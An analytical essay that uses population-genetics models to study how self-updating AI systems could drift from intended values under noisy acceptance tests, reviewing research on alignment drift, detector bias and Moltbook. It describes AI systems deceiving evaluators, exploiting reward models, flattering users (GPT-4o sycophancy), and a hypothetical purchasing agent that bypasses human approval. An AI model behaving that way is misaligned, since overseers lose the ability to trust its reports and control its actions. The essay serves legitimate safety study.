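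Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. Domestication also lasts only as long as people control reproduction. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", which Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks would be gravely dangerous. A system that approves its own updates is an intermediate case. People may still decide whether it runs at all, but its own acceptance test, rather than a human breeder, determines which version is kept. Boudry and Friederich expect that a self-improving system with foresight would choose deliberately, so selection would still not be blind. That is plausible for effects the system can detect, but for effects far below the standard error, a deliberate choice is hardly better than a blind one.

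They also discuss whether systems could become slightly more selfish in each generation without provoking a response from their designers, and find no compelling reason to expect it. The noisy test gives part of a reason, because steps well below the standard error would provoke no response, but it doesn't explain why the steps should all lead towards selfishness. A prediction of selfish AI needs that explanation. A prediction of value drift doesn't, because drift can end in any values other than the intended ones.

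Another difference is that digital systems can be copied exactly. Organisms keep mutating because their cells copy DNA imperfectly, but a digital system that adopts no proposals doesn't change, and its developers can slow value drift by adopting fewer. They can also restore a stored version exactly, which a population cannot do once a harmful mutation has reached fixation. An archive helps only if somebody notices the loss, however, and in the example of the 1,000 proposals, comparing each version with the next would not reveal it.

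The size of the steps matters less because the formula applies to large changes as well as small ones. A proposal that does harm equal to five standard errors passes less than once in a million attempts, provided that the test measures that harm. When changes are large, accumulation is less important because one change can do as much damage as a thousand small ones, and the danger comes mainly from harm the test doesn't measure.

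### Harris's tree of designs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) builds a new model for AI instead of adapting an old one. It replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs, in which each program has a certain probability of designing each of its possible successors. People do not control these probabilities, but they control a program's fitness, the amount of computing power they give to its successors. A lineage never returns to an earlier design. Harris justifies this assumption by the number of possible programs, which has about 2.4 trillion digits for programs that fit into one terabyte of memory.

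In this model, fitness can fall, even to zero, if every program designs only successors that are worse than itself, because people then have nothing better to give their computing power to. The program with the highest fitness today also does not always win in the long run. Harris shows that success depends on the *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which a program's whole line of descent grows per generation.

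Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, so each copy leaves two successors, but the successors it designs and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1.5 and always designs successors with the same fitness. A's line grows faster for one generation and then stops growing, so its lineage exponent is 1 while B's is 1.5, and B's descendants take over.

Harris then finds a condition under which fitness must rise, which he calls *η-locking*. Every program must have a probability of at least η (eta) of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If 10% of A's successors are locked copies, the locked copies double every generation while the rest of the line stays the same size. They make up 64% of A's line after five generations and 98% after ten. A's lineage exponent rises to 2, and A's line now beats B's.

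By the general theorem, if η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program has or approaches. A weaker condition requires only that each program has at least a probability η of producing a successor no worse than itself. Because that successor may have worse descendants of its own, this condition does not guarantee convergence, only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η = 0.1, this floor is a tenth of the maximum.

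The drawback of the stronger guarantee is that the model protects what a lineage has achieved by ending self-modification almost everywhere. Harris also proves that the locked copies, which no longer modify themselves, eventually make up almost the whole population, while a shrinking fraction of programs continues to explore.

The theorem is less reassuring about value drift than it sounds, because its model leaves out genetic drift and testing error. Fitness and design probabilities fully determine each program's share of the population, as if the population were infinite. In the model, fitness declines only because of bad designs, and locking works because people reliably give more computing power to the better program. That assumption fails when two programs differ by much less than the standard error of the test people use to compare them.

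A program can also be fit without having the intended values. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of real capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators, with each inherited independently. Under η-locking, evolution then maximises both. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, which would remove the specific reward for deceiving people. Programs could still exploit weaknesses in the task, and a population that is excellent on average may not be good enough if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

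### Faster search for the wrong target

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) compares natural selection with "agent-directed evolution". In its model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only those who chose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Lo and Zhao suddenly raise this probability for one action from 40% to 60% and measure how quickly the population recovers its lost growth.

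At the start, one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. With natural selection alone, these few must outgrow everyone else, and the population takes about 145 generations to reduce the lost growth to 1% of its initial value. If the others can also learn, and pass on a tenth of the needed correction each generation, it takes 22 generations. If they also generate one variant of themselves per generation and continue from it, the average falls to 6.2. Testing several variants and keeping the best is even faster.

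All of this assumes that search and learning are directed at the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao also analyse agents that improve towards a wrong target. These agents approach it as fast as they would have approached the right one, and their evaluator records steady progress. More variants per generation only make them reach it sooner. In the simulated set-up with one variant per generation, agents with a target of 55% instead of 60% halve their distance from it in less than two generations. Their lineage then has a permanent growth disadvantage of about 0.5% per generation.

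The population as a whole recovers, because the lineage with the correct behaviour still reproduces slightly faster. But by Lo and Zhao's formula, the remaining loss takes about 68 generations to halve in this example. The closer the wrong target is to the right one, the weaker the selection against it and the slower the recovery. This is similar to Ohta's point that selection is weakest against small harms, although the effect here doesn't depend on a small population.

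Recovery requires a rival lineage that behaves correctly and reproduction that depends on real outcomes. A single system that approves its own updates has neither. If its test rewards the wrong thing, the system moves towards the wrong target and stays there until somebody changes the test, because no competitor outgrows it. This movement has a definite direction and can be fast, unlike the change produced by the 1,000 proposals in the noisy test.

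### Which results carry over

The nearly neutral threshold is the part of the theory that applies best to a system that approves its own updates. Any test with random error will approve changes whose harm is well below its standard error almost as often as it approves harmless ones. This follows from the formula for Φ and requires no assumptions about genes, competition or how proposals arise. The result that neutral changes accumulate regardless of population size also carries over well, because making a test more precise does not protect a value that the test leaves out.

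The drift barrier applies only partly to a system that approves its own updates. Safety improvements worth 0.02 points pass the example's test 51% of the time, barely more often than equally small harms, so a system that improves by blind trial and error would stop making progress once the available improvements were about this small. But a designer who understands the improvements can combine a hundred of them in one proposal. If their effects add up, the proposal is worth two points and passes 98% of the time.

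Population genetics cannot predict how fast a system's values will change, or whether they will get worse. A random change to a working organism is more likely to break something than to improve it, but we can't assume the same of designed proposals. The loss of 9.8 points assumed that every proposal makes the system 0.02 points worse. If every proposal made it 0.02 points better instead, the same test would pass about 508 of the 1,000, and the system would end up 10.2 points better. At this level of precision, the test has almost no effect on whether the system improves or gets worse, which depends on the proposals it receives.

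## Do small accepted changes cancel out or add up?

Real proposals will be a mixture of small improvements and small harms. Suppose each of the purchasing system's 1,000 proposals is equally likely to raise or lower its true safety score by 0.02 points, and all go through the same noisy test. About 50.8% of the improvements and 49.2% of the harms pass, so the score rises by about 0.16 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. When every proposal was harmful, steps of the same size lowered the score by 9.8 points.

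If a share q of the 1,000 proposals is harmful, the expected result is 20 × (0.508 − q) points. The system breaks even when 50.8% of the proposals are harmful and loses 0.84 points when 55% are. For other step sizes, the break-even share is Φ(δ/σ), where δ is the step size and σ is the test's standard error, so it reaches 84% when the two are equal. The test can therefore offset a strong bias toward harmful proposals if the changes are large, but hardly any if they are tiny.

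### Three kinds of accumulation

Changes that are independent and average zero cancel only partly. Let a be the standard deviation of the change that one proposal makes, counting a rejected proposal as no change. After T proposals, the expected squared distance from the start is a²T, so the typical distance is a√T, and a hundred times as many proposals take the system ten times as far. This unbiased walk describes a value that does not affect whether a proposal is accepted and that proposals raise as often as they lower.

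In a biased walk, each proposal also moves the system by an average amount b in one direction, which adds up to bT after T proposals. At first, this total is smaller than the typical random movement, a√T. With 55% harmful proposals, b is 0.00084 points and a is 0.014, so the bias becomes the larger of the two only after about 280 proposals.

A random walk with a restoring force is pulled back towards its starting point, more strongly the further away it is. If steps have a typical size a and each proposal undoes, on average, a fraction k of the distance from the start, the spread stops growing at about a/√(2k), because the pull then removes as much variance as each new proposal adds.

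| Kind of walk | Typical distance after T proposals | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (a = 0.014) | a√T | 0.45 points | 4.5 points |
| Biased (b = 0.00084) | bT, once T is large | 0.84 points | 84 points |
| Restoring force (k = 0.01) | at most a/√(2k) | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

Steps that favour no direction can still do steadily growing harm. If a system starts with exactly the intended values, its first step must move it away from them. If it is already at a distance D from them and takes a step of length r in a random direction, its expected squared distance rises from D² to D² + r². So if harm is proportional to the squared distance, the expected harm grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

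The bias may also change, because the updated system writes the next proposals. Chen and colleagues think repeatedly selecting locally successful updates could cause drift, and ask whether this selection changes which updates are proposed later.

### Ratchets and repairs in biology

The best-known biased walk in genetics is Muller's ratchet. In an asexual population, offspring inherit every harmful mutation in their parent's genome. The individuals with the fewest such mutations are often a small group, and by chance they may all fail to leave descendants, which is called a "click" of the ratchet. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* explains that this loss is permanent because, in a long genome, mutations that exactly reverse earlier ones are too rare to matter.

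Suppose each newborn has on average U new harmful mutations, each of which reduces fitness by a fraction s. In a very large population, the share of individuals without any harmful mutations settles at e^(−U/s). With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, this share is 0.7%. In a population of 1,000, that is about seven individuals, too few for the group to last long.

Mitochondria have their own DNA and pass it on largely without recombination. Howe and Denver (2008), in *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, found signs of the ratchet in wild strains of a small worm. Many strains had mitochondrial deletions that disrupt gene function, and strains with a higher proportion of these deletions had fewer offspring. But some strains also had mutations that probably counter the ratchet by keeping the level of deletions down.

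Sex protects against Muller's ratchet because it can combine the undamaged parts of two genomes, but it doesn't stop mutations from accumulating if they are too mild for selection to remove. Kondrashov (1995), in *Contamination of the genome by very slightly deleterious mutations*, calculated how much harm these should do. If mutation is equally frequent in both directions and the disadvantage is below about 1/(4Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, the harmful variant is present about half the time. Many vertebrates have an Ne of about 10,000 and a genome of about a billion positions. Kondrashov supposed that a tenth of the positions matter, with an average disadvantage of one in a million. With two copies of each position, an individual carries about 100 million harmful variants. Their combined effect is 100 "lethal equivalents", enough to kill the individual a hundred times over.

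The damage in this example has a limit. In a perfect genome, every mutation that matters is harmful, but once half the positions are wrong, mutations repair the genome as often as they damage it. The walk is then no longer biased, and the damage levels off, though nothing could live with that much of it.

Biologists have proposed several reasons why vertebrates have nevertheless survived. Charlesworth (2013), in *Why we are not dead 100 times over*, offers two. One is soft selection, in which individuals compete for a limited resource and only their relative fitness matters, so a population can survive if everyone in it is equally burdened. This would not help with value drift, because a system's values have to match the intended ones, not just be as good as a competitor's.

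Charlesworth's other explanation is that many positions in the genome affect the same trait, and selection keeps the trait near its best value. A variant that increases body size, for example, is harmful when a population's average body size is above the best value and useful when it is below. Even weak selection on the trait keeps the total harm modest, because a change at one position can make up for a change at another.

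A compensatory mutation repairs the damage done by a harmful mutation without reversing it. *From Bad to Good* cites two estimates of how common such repairs are. In a virus that infects bacteria, about 70% of recoveries from a harmful mutation came from compensation instead of reversal. Across a wide range of organisms, there were about 12 possible compensatory mutations for each harmful one.

If damage creates opportunities for repair, decline should slow as it proceeds. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) observed this in viruses they kept in very small populations. Fitness fell and then leveled off, mainly because beneficial mutations became much more frequent as fitness declined.

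A few large repairs can also outweigh many small harms. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, simulated a population of 20,000 with human-like mutation rates for 200,000 generations. In a representative run, 56,255 harmful and 6,387 beneficial mutations reached fixation. The beneficial ones had effects about a hundred times larger on average, so they more than made up for the harm. For example, many small mutations may each make one protein fold slightly worse, and a single improvement to a helper molecule can make all of those proteins fold better. In these simulations, modest assumptions about beneficial mutations were enough to resolve Kondrashov's paradox, although he had argued that such mutations could not resolve it.

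Melissa and Desai (2023), in *A dynamical limit to evolutionary adaptation*, calculated when beneficial and harmful mutations exactly offset each other, and found that many mutations can still spread quickly while average fitness stays the same. Only some patterns of epistasis drive a population towards this state, so beneficial mutations don't always come to offset harmful ones. An AI system's test score could likewise stay constant while the system changes a great deal.

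### Where damage and repair balance

In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) calculated how often a population will have each possible genotype in the long run. Their result follows from Kimura's formula when only one mutation at a time is spreading or disappearing. Suppose genotype B's log fitness is s higher than genotype A's, and mutations between them are equally frequent in both directions. By the ratio that Paixão and colleagues derived, a mutation from B to A is e^(−2(N−1)s) times as likely to fix as one from A to B. In the long run, the population must move in both directions equally often, so it spends e^(2(N−1)s) times as long at B as at A.

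The same reasoning applies to any chain of genotypes. Writing F(x) for the log fitness of genotype x, and N for N − 1 because the difference is negligible in all but tiny populations, the stationary distribution is

**P(x) ∝ P₀(x) e^(2NF(x))**

where P₀(x) is how often x would occur if selection did nothing. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* compares this to the balance of energy and entropy in physics. Selection favours genotypes with high fitness, while mutation favours whatever kind of genotype is most numerous. As the population grows, selection counts for more, and *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* describes how the distribution then concentrates near the highest fitness.

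Now suppose an organism has n independent traits, and a deviation xᵢ from the best value of trait i lowers log fitness by cxᵢ². Mutations push each trait up and down equally, so P₀ is flat. The distribution of each trait is then proportional to e^(−2Ncxᵢ²), which is a normal distribution with variance 1/(4Nc). The average loss per trait is c times this variance, or 1/(4N), and the total expected loss is

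**n/(4N)**

The expected loss of log fitness does not depend on the steepness c. A steeper penalty keeps the traits closer to their best values, but a deviation of a given size lowers fitness more, and the two effects cancel. With 100 traits, the expected loss is 0.25 in a population of 100 and 0.025 in a population of 1,000.

Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007) derived a more general formula in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*. If the penalty grows with the distance from the optimum raised to the power Q, the expected loss is about n/(2QN) for n traits and a population of size N. The loss therefore depends on the shape of the penalty but not on its steepness. Mutation size affects only how long the population takes to reach balance. They applied the formula to two viruses, which settled at lower fitness in smaller populations, as the theory predicts.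 However, they estimated the number of traits from the same data, so the experiments do not test the predicted size of the loss.

The formula can be applied to the purchasing system, whose test separates small harms from small benefits about as well as natural selection does in a population of 80. Suppose the safety score depends on 100 independent traits with quadratic penalties, and each proposal moves one trait slightly up or down with equal probability. The score then settles about 31 points below its maximum. If the test's standard error were a tenth as large, the loss would be about 3 points.

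Reaching that balance can take a long time. If the first step away from a trait's ideal value lowers the score by 0.02 points, the first 1,000 proposals lower it by about 9 points in total, and the score comes close to its final level only after about 10,000. The decline in this model eventually levels off, but it would look steady to anyone who saw only the first 1,000 proposals.

The bound on drift depends on both the test and the proposals. If proposals favour one direction, the balance shifts that way. If the test omits a trait, nothing pulls that trait back, and it follows an unbiased random walk. *An exact steady state solution of Fisher's geometric model and other models* (Sella, 2009) also requires each genotype's fitness to stay constant. A system that can change its own acceptance test doesn't meet this condition.

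### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which Clymer and colleagues published in November 2025, predicts that AI systems will eventually become misaligned even if they are selected for apparent alignment, when the metrics used are "fixed and unreliable". They compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot's heat is in an unusually specific arrangement, which random molecular motion disrupts. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so haphazard changes to a system's weights or memory should tend to destroy it. A burner can keep the pot warm only until its gas runs out, and they suspect that selection on a fixed set of metrics can also preserve alignment only for a limited time.

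The physical analogy doesn't establish this last step, and they admit that the resemblance may be a coincidence. Their better evidence comes from training. When a language model trains for long enough against a fixed reward model (a program that scores its answers), it learns to exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by using words like "wedding" that happen to earn high scores. Developers therefore limit the number of training steps. A slight but constant tendency towards misalignment might similarly lead a model to find the flaws in a fixed set of alignment tests.

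Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own argument. An obviously misaligned system will fail the tests, so random changes would have to produce hidden misalignment. But hidden misalignment is also a narrow target, since the system must have the wrong goals and still do well on every test. The pot analogy doesn't explain why a system would move from one specific arrangement to another.

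According to the counting argument, many different goals might lead a capable system to behave well under observation, but only a few of them are the intended ones. If so, there would be far more ways for such a system to be secretly misaligned than aligned.

In the stationary distribution, even if the misaligned versions outnumber the aligned ones by a million to one, selection can still make an aligned version the more likely outcome if the misaligned ones score lower on the test. For the purchasing system's test, a gap of about 9 points would be enough. If the misaligned versions score just as well, the factor e^(2NF) is the same for both, and only P₀ matters. The outcome then depends on how many versions of each kind there are, provided that small accepted changes can lead from one region to the other.

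Nobody knows these numbers, and counting goals would not give them, because P₀ depends on where changes lead, and changes to a trained model do not produce goals at random. A reader of Clymer and colleagues' post pointed out that when a modification damages a model's fine-tuning (the later training that shapes its behaviour), the model should fall back towards its earlier behaviour of imitating text, which might be incoherent but would hardly be a hidden plan.

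Clymer and colleagues also found little sign of the predicted tendency in the models of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model not trained to be honest or harmless, produced mostly benign reasoning. Most of the misbehaviour they knew of resembled characters from the training text or habits that training had rewarded, rather than goals that a model had arrived at by chance. They concluded that the hypothesis was probably false for the agents of 2025, though it might fit more capable systems better.

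### Two toy models

Clymer and colleagues also built two small models to find out how quickly alignment might be lost. The first is a population of 10,000 agents that all start aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step and its own chance of being detected if it does, and selection removes the misaligned agents that are detected.

Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much more slowly than in a biased walk. Agents that become misaligned quickly tend to be caught early, which leaves a population of more stable ones. The average time until an agent becomes misaligned therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and the rate of loss falls as 1/t. Adding up 1/t gives a logarithm, so about as much alignment is lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

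This slowdown depends on having stable agents to select. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer agents whose probability of becoming misaligned was close to zero, much more misalignment built up before the slowdown. A single system that updates itself would not benefit from this effect, because it has no rivals.

The second model imitates ordinary training, in which many small adjustments raise a score. It has just four parameters: capability, alignment, and the bias and variance of a detector that measures alignment. The detector reports

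**min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)**

where 1 is a perfect result. Training rewards capability and a high report from the detector, and now and then it also gives alignment a small push downwards.

The detector increasingly exaggerated alignment during training, partly because of noise. The report cannot exceed 1, so random errors lower the average report of even a perfectly aligned model. With 10% noise, that average is 0.96, and a bias of 0.2 raises it to 0.998. Training therefore favours some bias even if nothing pushes the model towards misalignment.

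The corrections are the other cause. The formula adds alignment and bias, so whenever the report is too low, training raises both. Suppose a push lowers alignment by 0.1 and training restores the report by adding 0.05 to alignment and 0.05 to the bias. Ignoring noise, ten rounds lower alignment from 1 to 0.5 while the detector still reports 1. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow also pushes the box further away.

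Adding a penalty for biasing the detector kept alignment from falling to zero in the four-parameter model, and a high enough penalty kept the model aligned. Such a penalty could arise naturally if a lie detector relied on internal representations that a model also uses for other tasks, such as writing code, because distorting them would make the model worse at those tasks. The four-parameter model shows only that the outcome depends on the size of the penalty, and nobody has measured how large it is in real systems.

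Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be "inaccurate, or unproblematic", but they still consider it a real possibility. Their small fine-tuning experiment was inconclusive. Even if alignment does tend to decay, developers may improve their tests faster than misaligned behaviour comes to evade the old ones. This argument is weaker for a system that approves its own updates with a fixed test, because the hypothesis is about fixed tests.

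### The Moltbook trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, named after a social network for AI agents. They argue that a society of agents cannot continuously self-evolve in complete isolation from human correction without its safety changing.

Their proof describes safety by an ideal distribution π*, which gives the probability of every possible output under human standards. The system's own distribution after t rounds is Pₜ, and its departure from safety is

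**D = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z)/Pₜ(z))**

summed over all outputs z. This is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the system hardly ever produces outputs that the ideal system would often produce. In each round, the agents generate N samples (N is not a population size here) and train only on those. Isolation means that the next state depends on the current state and on chance, with no new information about π*.

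The system's information about π* can therefore never increase. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that it must decrease, but their inequality also allows it to stay the same. For example, a system could keep an unchanged copy of its original version and check every update against it. The system would still be isolated by their definition, because it would learn nothing new about human values, but it would not lose what it knew at the start. Their model excludes this case by assuming that every agent retrains on the latest samples, yet they recommend regularly comparing the system with the original model and returning to an earlier version when the difference is too large.

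The theorem about growing departure from safety needs two further conditions. The first is that some part of safe behaviour has already become so rare that it seldom appears among the N samples. If the system shows a behaviour once in 10,000 outputs and trains on 1,000 samples, about 90% of rounds contain no example of it. The second is that a behaviour tends to become rarer whenever neither it nor anything similar appears in the samples. This is plausible for some kinds of training, but it is most of what the theorem was supposed to show. The formal conclusion is therefore that isolated systems "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the impossibility that Wang and colleagues announce.

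Their measure also counts some harmless changes as a loss of safety. A system that gives the same safe answer to everything differs from the ideal system, π*, because its answers are less varied, but it may be no more dangerous than before.

Wang and colleagues had agents built on the small language model Qwen3-8B update themselves in isolation for 20 rounds, some by retraining and others by collecting memories. Both kinds became less truthful and easier to trick into harmful answers. In the retrained agents, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The starting score was already high, so these agents had little resistance to such attacks to lose. The experiment did not compare either kind with agents that received outside correction, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to isolation.

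The evidence from Moltbook consists of individual threads, including one in which agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined in. In these threads, agents agreed with each other when they should have objected, but the threads do not record whether any system's values changed from one update to the next.

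## How can changes be harmless one at a time and harmful together?

The effect of a change often depends on what else the system has already changed, which the calculations so far mostly left out. In a hypothetical example, the purchasing system adopts a rule that lets it pay an invoice without approval if the invoice matches a purchase order. This is harmless as long as people write the purchase orders. Later the system proposes to write missing purchase orders itself, so that its records are complete. That would also be harmless if a person still had to approve every invoice. With both rules in place, the system can write an order to match any invoice that arrives and then pay the invoice, although nobody has approved the purchase.

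Geneticists call this kind of dependence epistasis. It is the difference between the effect of making two changes together and the sum of their separate effects:

**E = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)**

In the example, each rule has no effect on safety by itself, so epistasis accounts for all of the harm.

### Conflicts between pairs of changes

Biologists know this problem from hybrids. Two healthy populations with a common ancestor can produce sterile or sickly offspring when they interbreed. Suppose the ancestor has the gene variants a and b. One population replaces a with A, and the other replaces b with B. A has undergone selection only alongside b, and B only alongside a. A and B first occur together in a hybrid, where they may be incompatible. Geneticists call such a conflict a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility, after Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller.

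The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of changes. The second change can conflict with the first, the third with either of the first two, and so on. For K changes, the number of pairs is therefore 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (K − 1), which equals

**K(K − 1)/2**

Ten changes form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Someone who tests each of the hundred changes separately on the original system examines none of these combinations.

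If each pair of changes has a 0.1% chance of conflicting, ten changes will most likely have no conflicts, a hundred will have about five, and a thousand about 500. The geneticist H. Allen Orr predicted that conflicts between diverging species would grow in this way, roughly with the square of the number of genetic differences, as *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* explains. Biologists call this the snowball effect.

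There is some evidence that conflicts accumulate faster than changes do. *Interspecific Tests of Allelism Reveal the Evolutionary Timing and Pattern of Accumulation* reports that in *Solanum*, the plant genus that includes tomatoes, the number of gene locations involved in seed sterility grows faster than the evolutionary distance between species. But the effect depends on how the changes work. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* points out that simulated conflicts grow only in proportion to the number of differences in Fisher's model, where fitness depends on how far an organism's traits are from their best values. K differences allow K(K − 1)/2 possible conflicts between pairs, but the share that occur may be tiny.

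A system that tests each proposed change on its latest version has an advantage over two separated populations, because it tests every new change together with all the earlier ones. The hundredth test covers 99 pairs of changes. However, a conflict between two changes appears only on tasks that involve both. If each change affects an independent 5% of tasks, 0.25% of tasks involve both. A test with 400 tasks then includes one such task on average, and more than a third of such tests include none.

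The advantage also disappears when a developer combines parts that have only been tested separately, or merges separate lines of development. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined add-on skills for AI agents from a public registry. Of the 1,520 skills collected, 651 passed a check of what each skill can do, forming 211,575 pairs. A scanner flagged 22% of the pairs for having a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. In an audit of 200 flagged cases, weighted to represent the whole set, only about 18% were real risks, which still implies thousands of risky pairs in a single registry. These risks concern what an agent could do, and whether it misused a combination depended mostly on the underlying model.

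OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

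OpenAI's staff designed these changes, so this was not self-modification. The company tested the combined model before release, and the results generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. Testing changes together is therefore only a partial remedy, because the tests must also measure the harm the combination causes.

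Anthropic added a line to the instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit the length of the agent's messages. The line passed several weeks of internal tests, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the instructions. After users complained, engineers found the problem by removing lines from the instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The loss was in skill rather than values, and the company reversed the change within four days, but a self-modifying system might have built many more changes on top of it.

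### Harm that turns into benefit

Interactions can also make a harmful change useful. Covert, Lenski, Wilke and Ofria studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete (*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, 2013). When they replaced every harmful mutation in some populations with a neutral or beneficial one, those populations ended up less fit than populations in which harmful mutations could occur.

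To find out why, the researchers took the line of descent that led to the most successful program in each population and undid its harmful mutations one at a time. Across 50 populations and 45,000 generations, they found 36 harmful mutations that had become part of a beneficial combination. Only 11 were necessary for further evolution, which stalled without them, possibly for a very long time.

*From Bad to Good* followed such reversals in simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules. Some initially harmful mutations spread to at least 95% of the population. In more than half of these cases, a later mutation made the harmful one beneficial before it had spread that far. This requires a high mutation rate, because the second mutation must arise before selection removes the first. A system that tests one proposal at a time and discards the failures removes a harmful change immediately, so a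 later change can make it beneficial only if the test wrongly approved it.

These studies show that a test result for a change holds only for the version in which the change was tested. They don't suggest that harmful combinations are as rare as useful ones, or that a system will keep the useful ones. The digital organisms and RNA molecules kept useful combinations because these improved reproduction, but an acceptance test may not measure the value at stake.

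### Changes that become hard to undo

Suppose that in its fortieth revision, the purchasing system starts to treat two days of silence from a manager as approval. The test finds no harm, because managers currently answer every request within a day. In later revisions, the system stops sending reminders, shortens delivery schedules and promises suppliers a decision within two days. Managers gradually get used to requests going through without a reply, and begin to overlook ones they would have refused. By the four-hundredth revision, removing the rule would delay hundreds of orders, so the removal would fail a test that counts late orders.

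Biologists call a change entrenched if later changes have made it more harmful to undo. Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014), in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, studied entrenchment in a simulated bacterial protein of 238 amino acids. Selection favoured the protein's original stability, and the effective population size was 10,000. In each of 100 runs, 50 mutations spread through the population one after another. Most were nearly neutral when they spread, and the protein lost on average about 0.05% of its fitness over the whole run.

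Shah and colleagues then undid each mutation at later points in the run. In about 81% of the comparisons, this was more harmful than undoing it immediately after it took over. On average, the later reversals reduced fitness by about 0.18% more, which is 18 times the nearly neutral threshold of 1/Ne. So although selection had barely affected the original mutations, it would almost always prevent their reversal.

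A mutation's effect also depended on the mutations that came before it. In about 79% of the comparisons, a mutation was less harmful when it took over than it would have been earlier in the run, and many would have been strongly harmful in the original protein. Testing a proposed change on an old version can therefore mislead us about its effect on the current one.

Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) later disputed how common entrenchment is. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, they argue that earlier simulations allowed changes that were not neutral. They used a statistical model to score how well the parts of each protein sequence fit together. Their simulation allowed a change only if the score stayed within the range found in the same protein across vertebrate species. After a long period of simulated evolution, undoing a single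 change still left the score within that range about 98% of the time.

The two simulations define harmlessness differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Shah and colleagues penalised every departure from a single best stability, while Schmelkin and colleagues accepted any stability within an observed range. Evidence from real organisms is also mixed. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* finds strong entrenchment in vertebrate and insect genomes at sites where selection mostly removes changes. *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* compares two HIV strains and finds entrenchment for only some of the differences between them.

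For an AI system, entrenchment would make a stored copy of an old version less useful than it seems. Developers can always restore the copy, but they lose every later improvement. If they try to remove only the bad change, they may break later changes that have come to depend on it.

### Harm that travels with an improvement

Hitchhiking is the spread of a neutral or harmful change because it is joined to a beneficial one. For example, if a bacterium with a slightly harmful mutation acquires a very useful one, its descendants inherit both, and the harmful mutation can spread with the useful one. The harmful mutation remains harmful, unlike a mutation that has turned beneficial.

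*Mistranslation Reduces Mutation Load in Evolving Proteins through Negative Epistasis* reports a probable example from proteins that researchers evolved in the laboratory for brighter fluorescence. Fourteen mutations each became common in only one population. Ten of them appeared harmful, judging by how their frequencies differed between experimental conditions, and hitchhiking could plausibly explain why they still became common.

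The hypothetical purchasing system described earlier proposes a rewrite of its negotiating instructions that gets better prices but drops a sentence telling it to point out suppliers' arithmetic mistakes, even when they favour the company. The acceptance test averages a capability score and a safety score, which includes honesty towards suppliers. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and has a standard error of 1 point.

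Suppose the rewrite raises capability by 3 points and lowers safety by 1, so the average rises by 1 point. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.71 points, and the rewrite passes with probability Φ(1/0.71), or 92%. If the system had proposed only to drop the sentence, the average would have fallen by half a point and the proposal would have passed 24% of the time. If the rewrite had to pass on its safety score alone, it would pass 16% of the time.

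More generally, let the combined score give capability a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w. Apart from measurement errors, the test accepts a proposal whenever

**w × capability gain ≥ (1 − w) × safety loss**

With equal weights, a one-point gain in capability can offset a one-point loss in safety. About 18 of 20 such rewrites would pass. The system would gain about 55 points of capability and lose 18 points of safety, while the combined score would rise by 18 points.

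A more precise test makes this problem worse. If the standard error were a tenth as large, nearly all of these rewrites would pass, because each really does improve the combined score. The nearly neutral harms described earlier, by contrast, passed because the test was too noisy to detect them.

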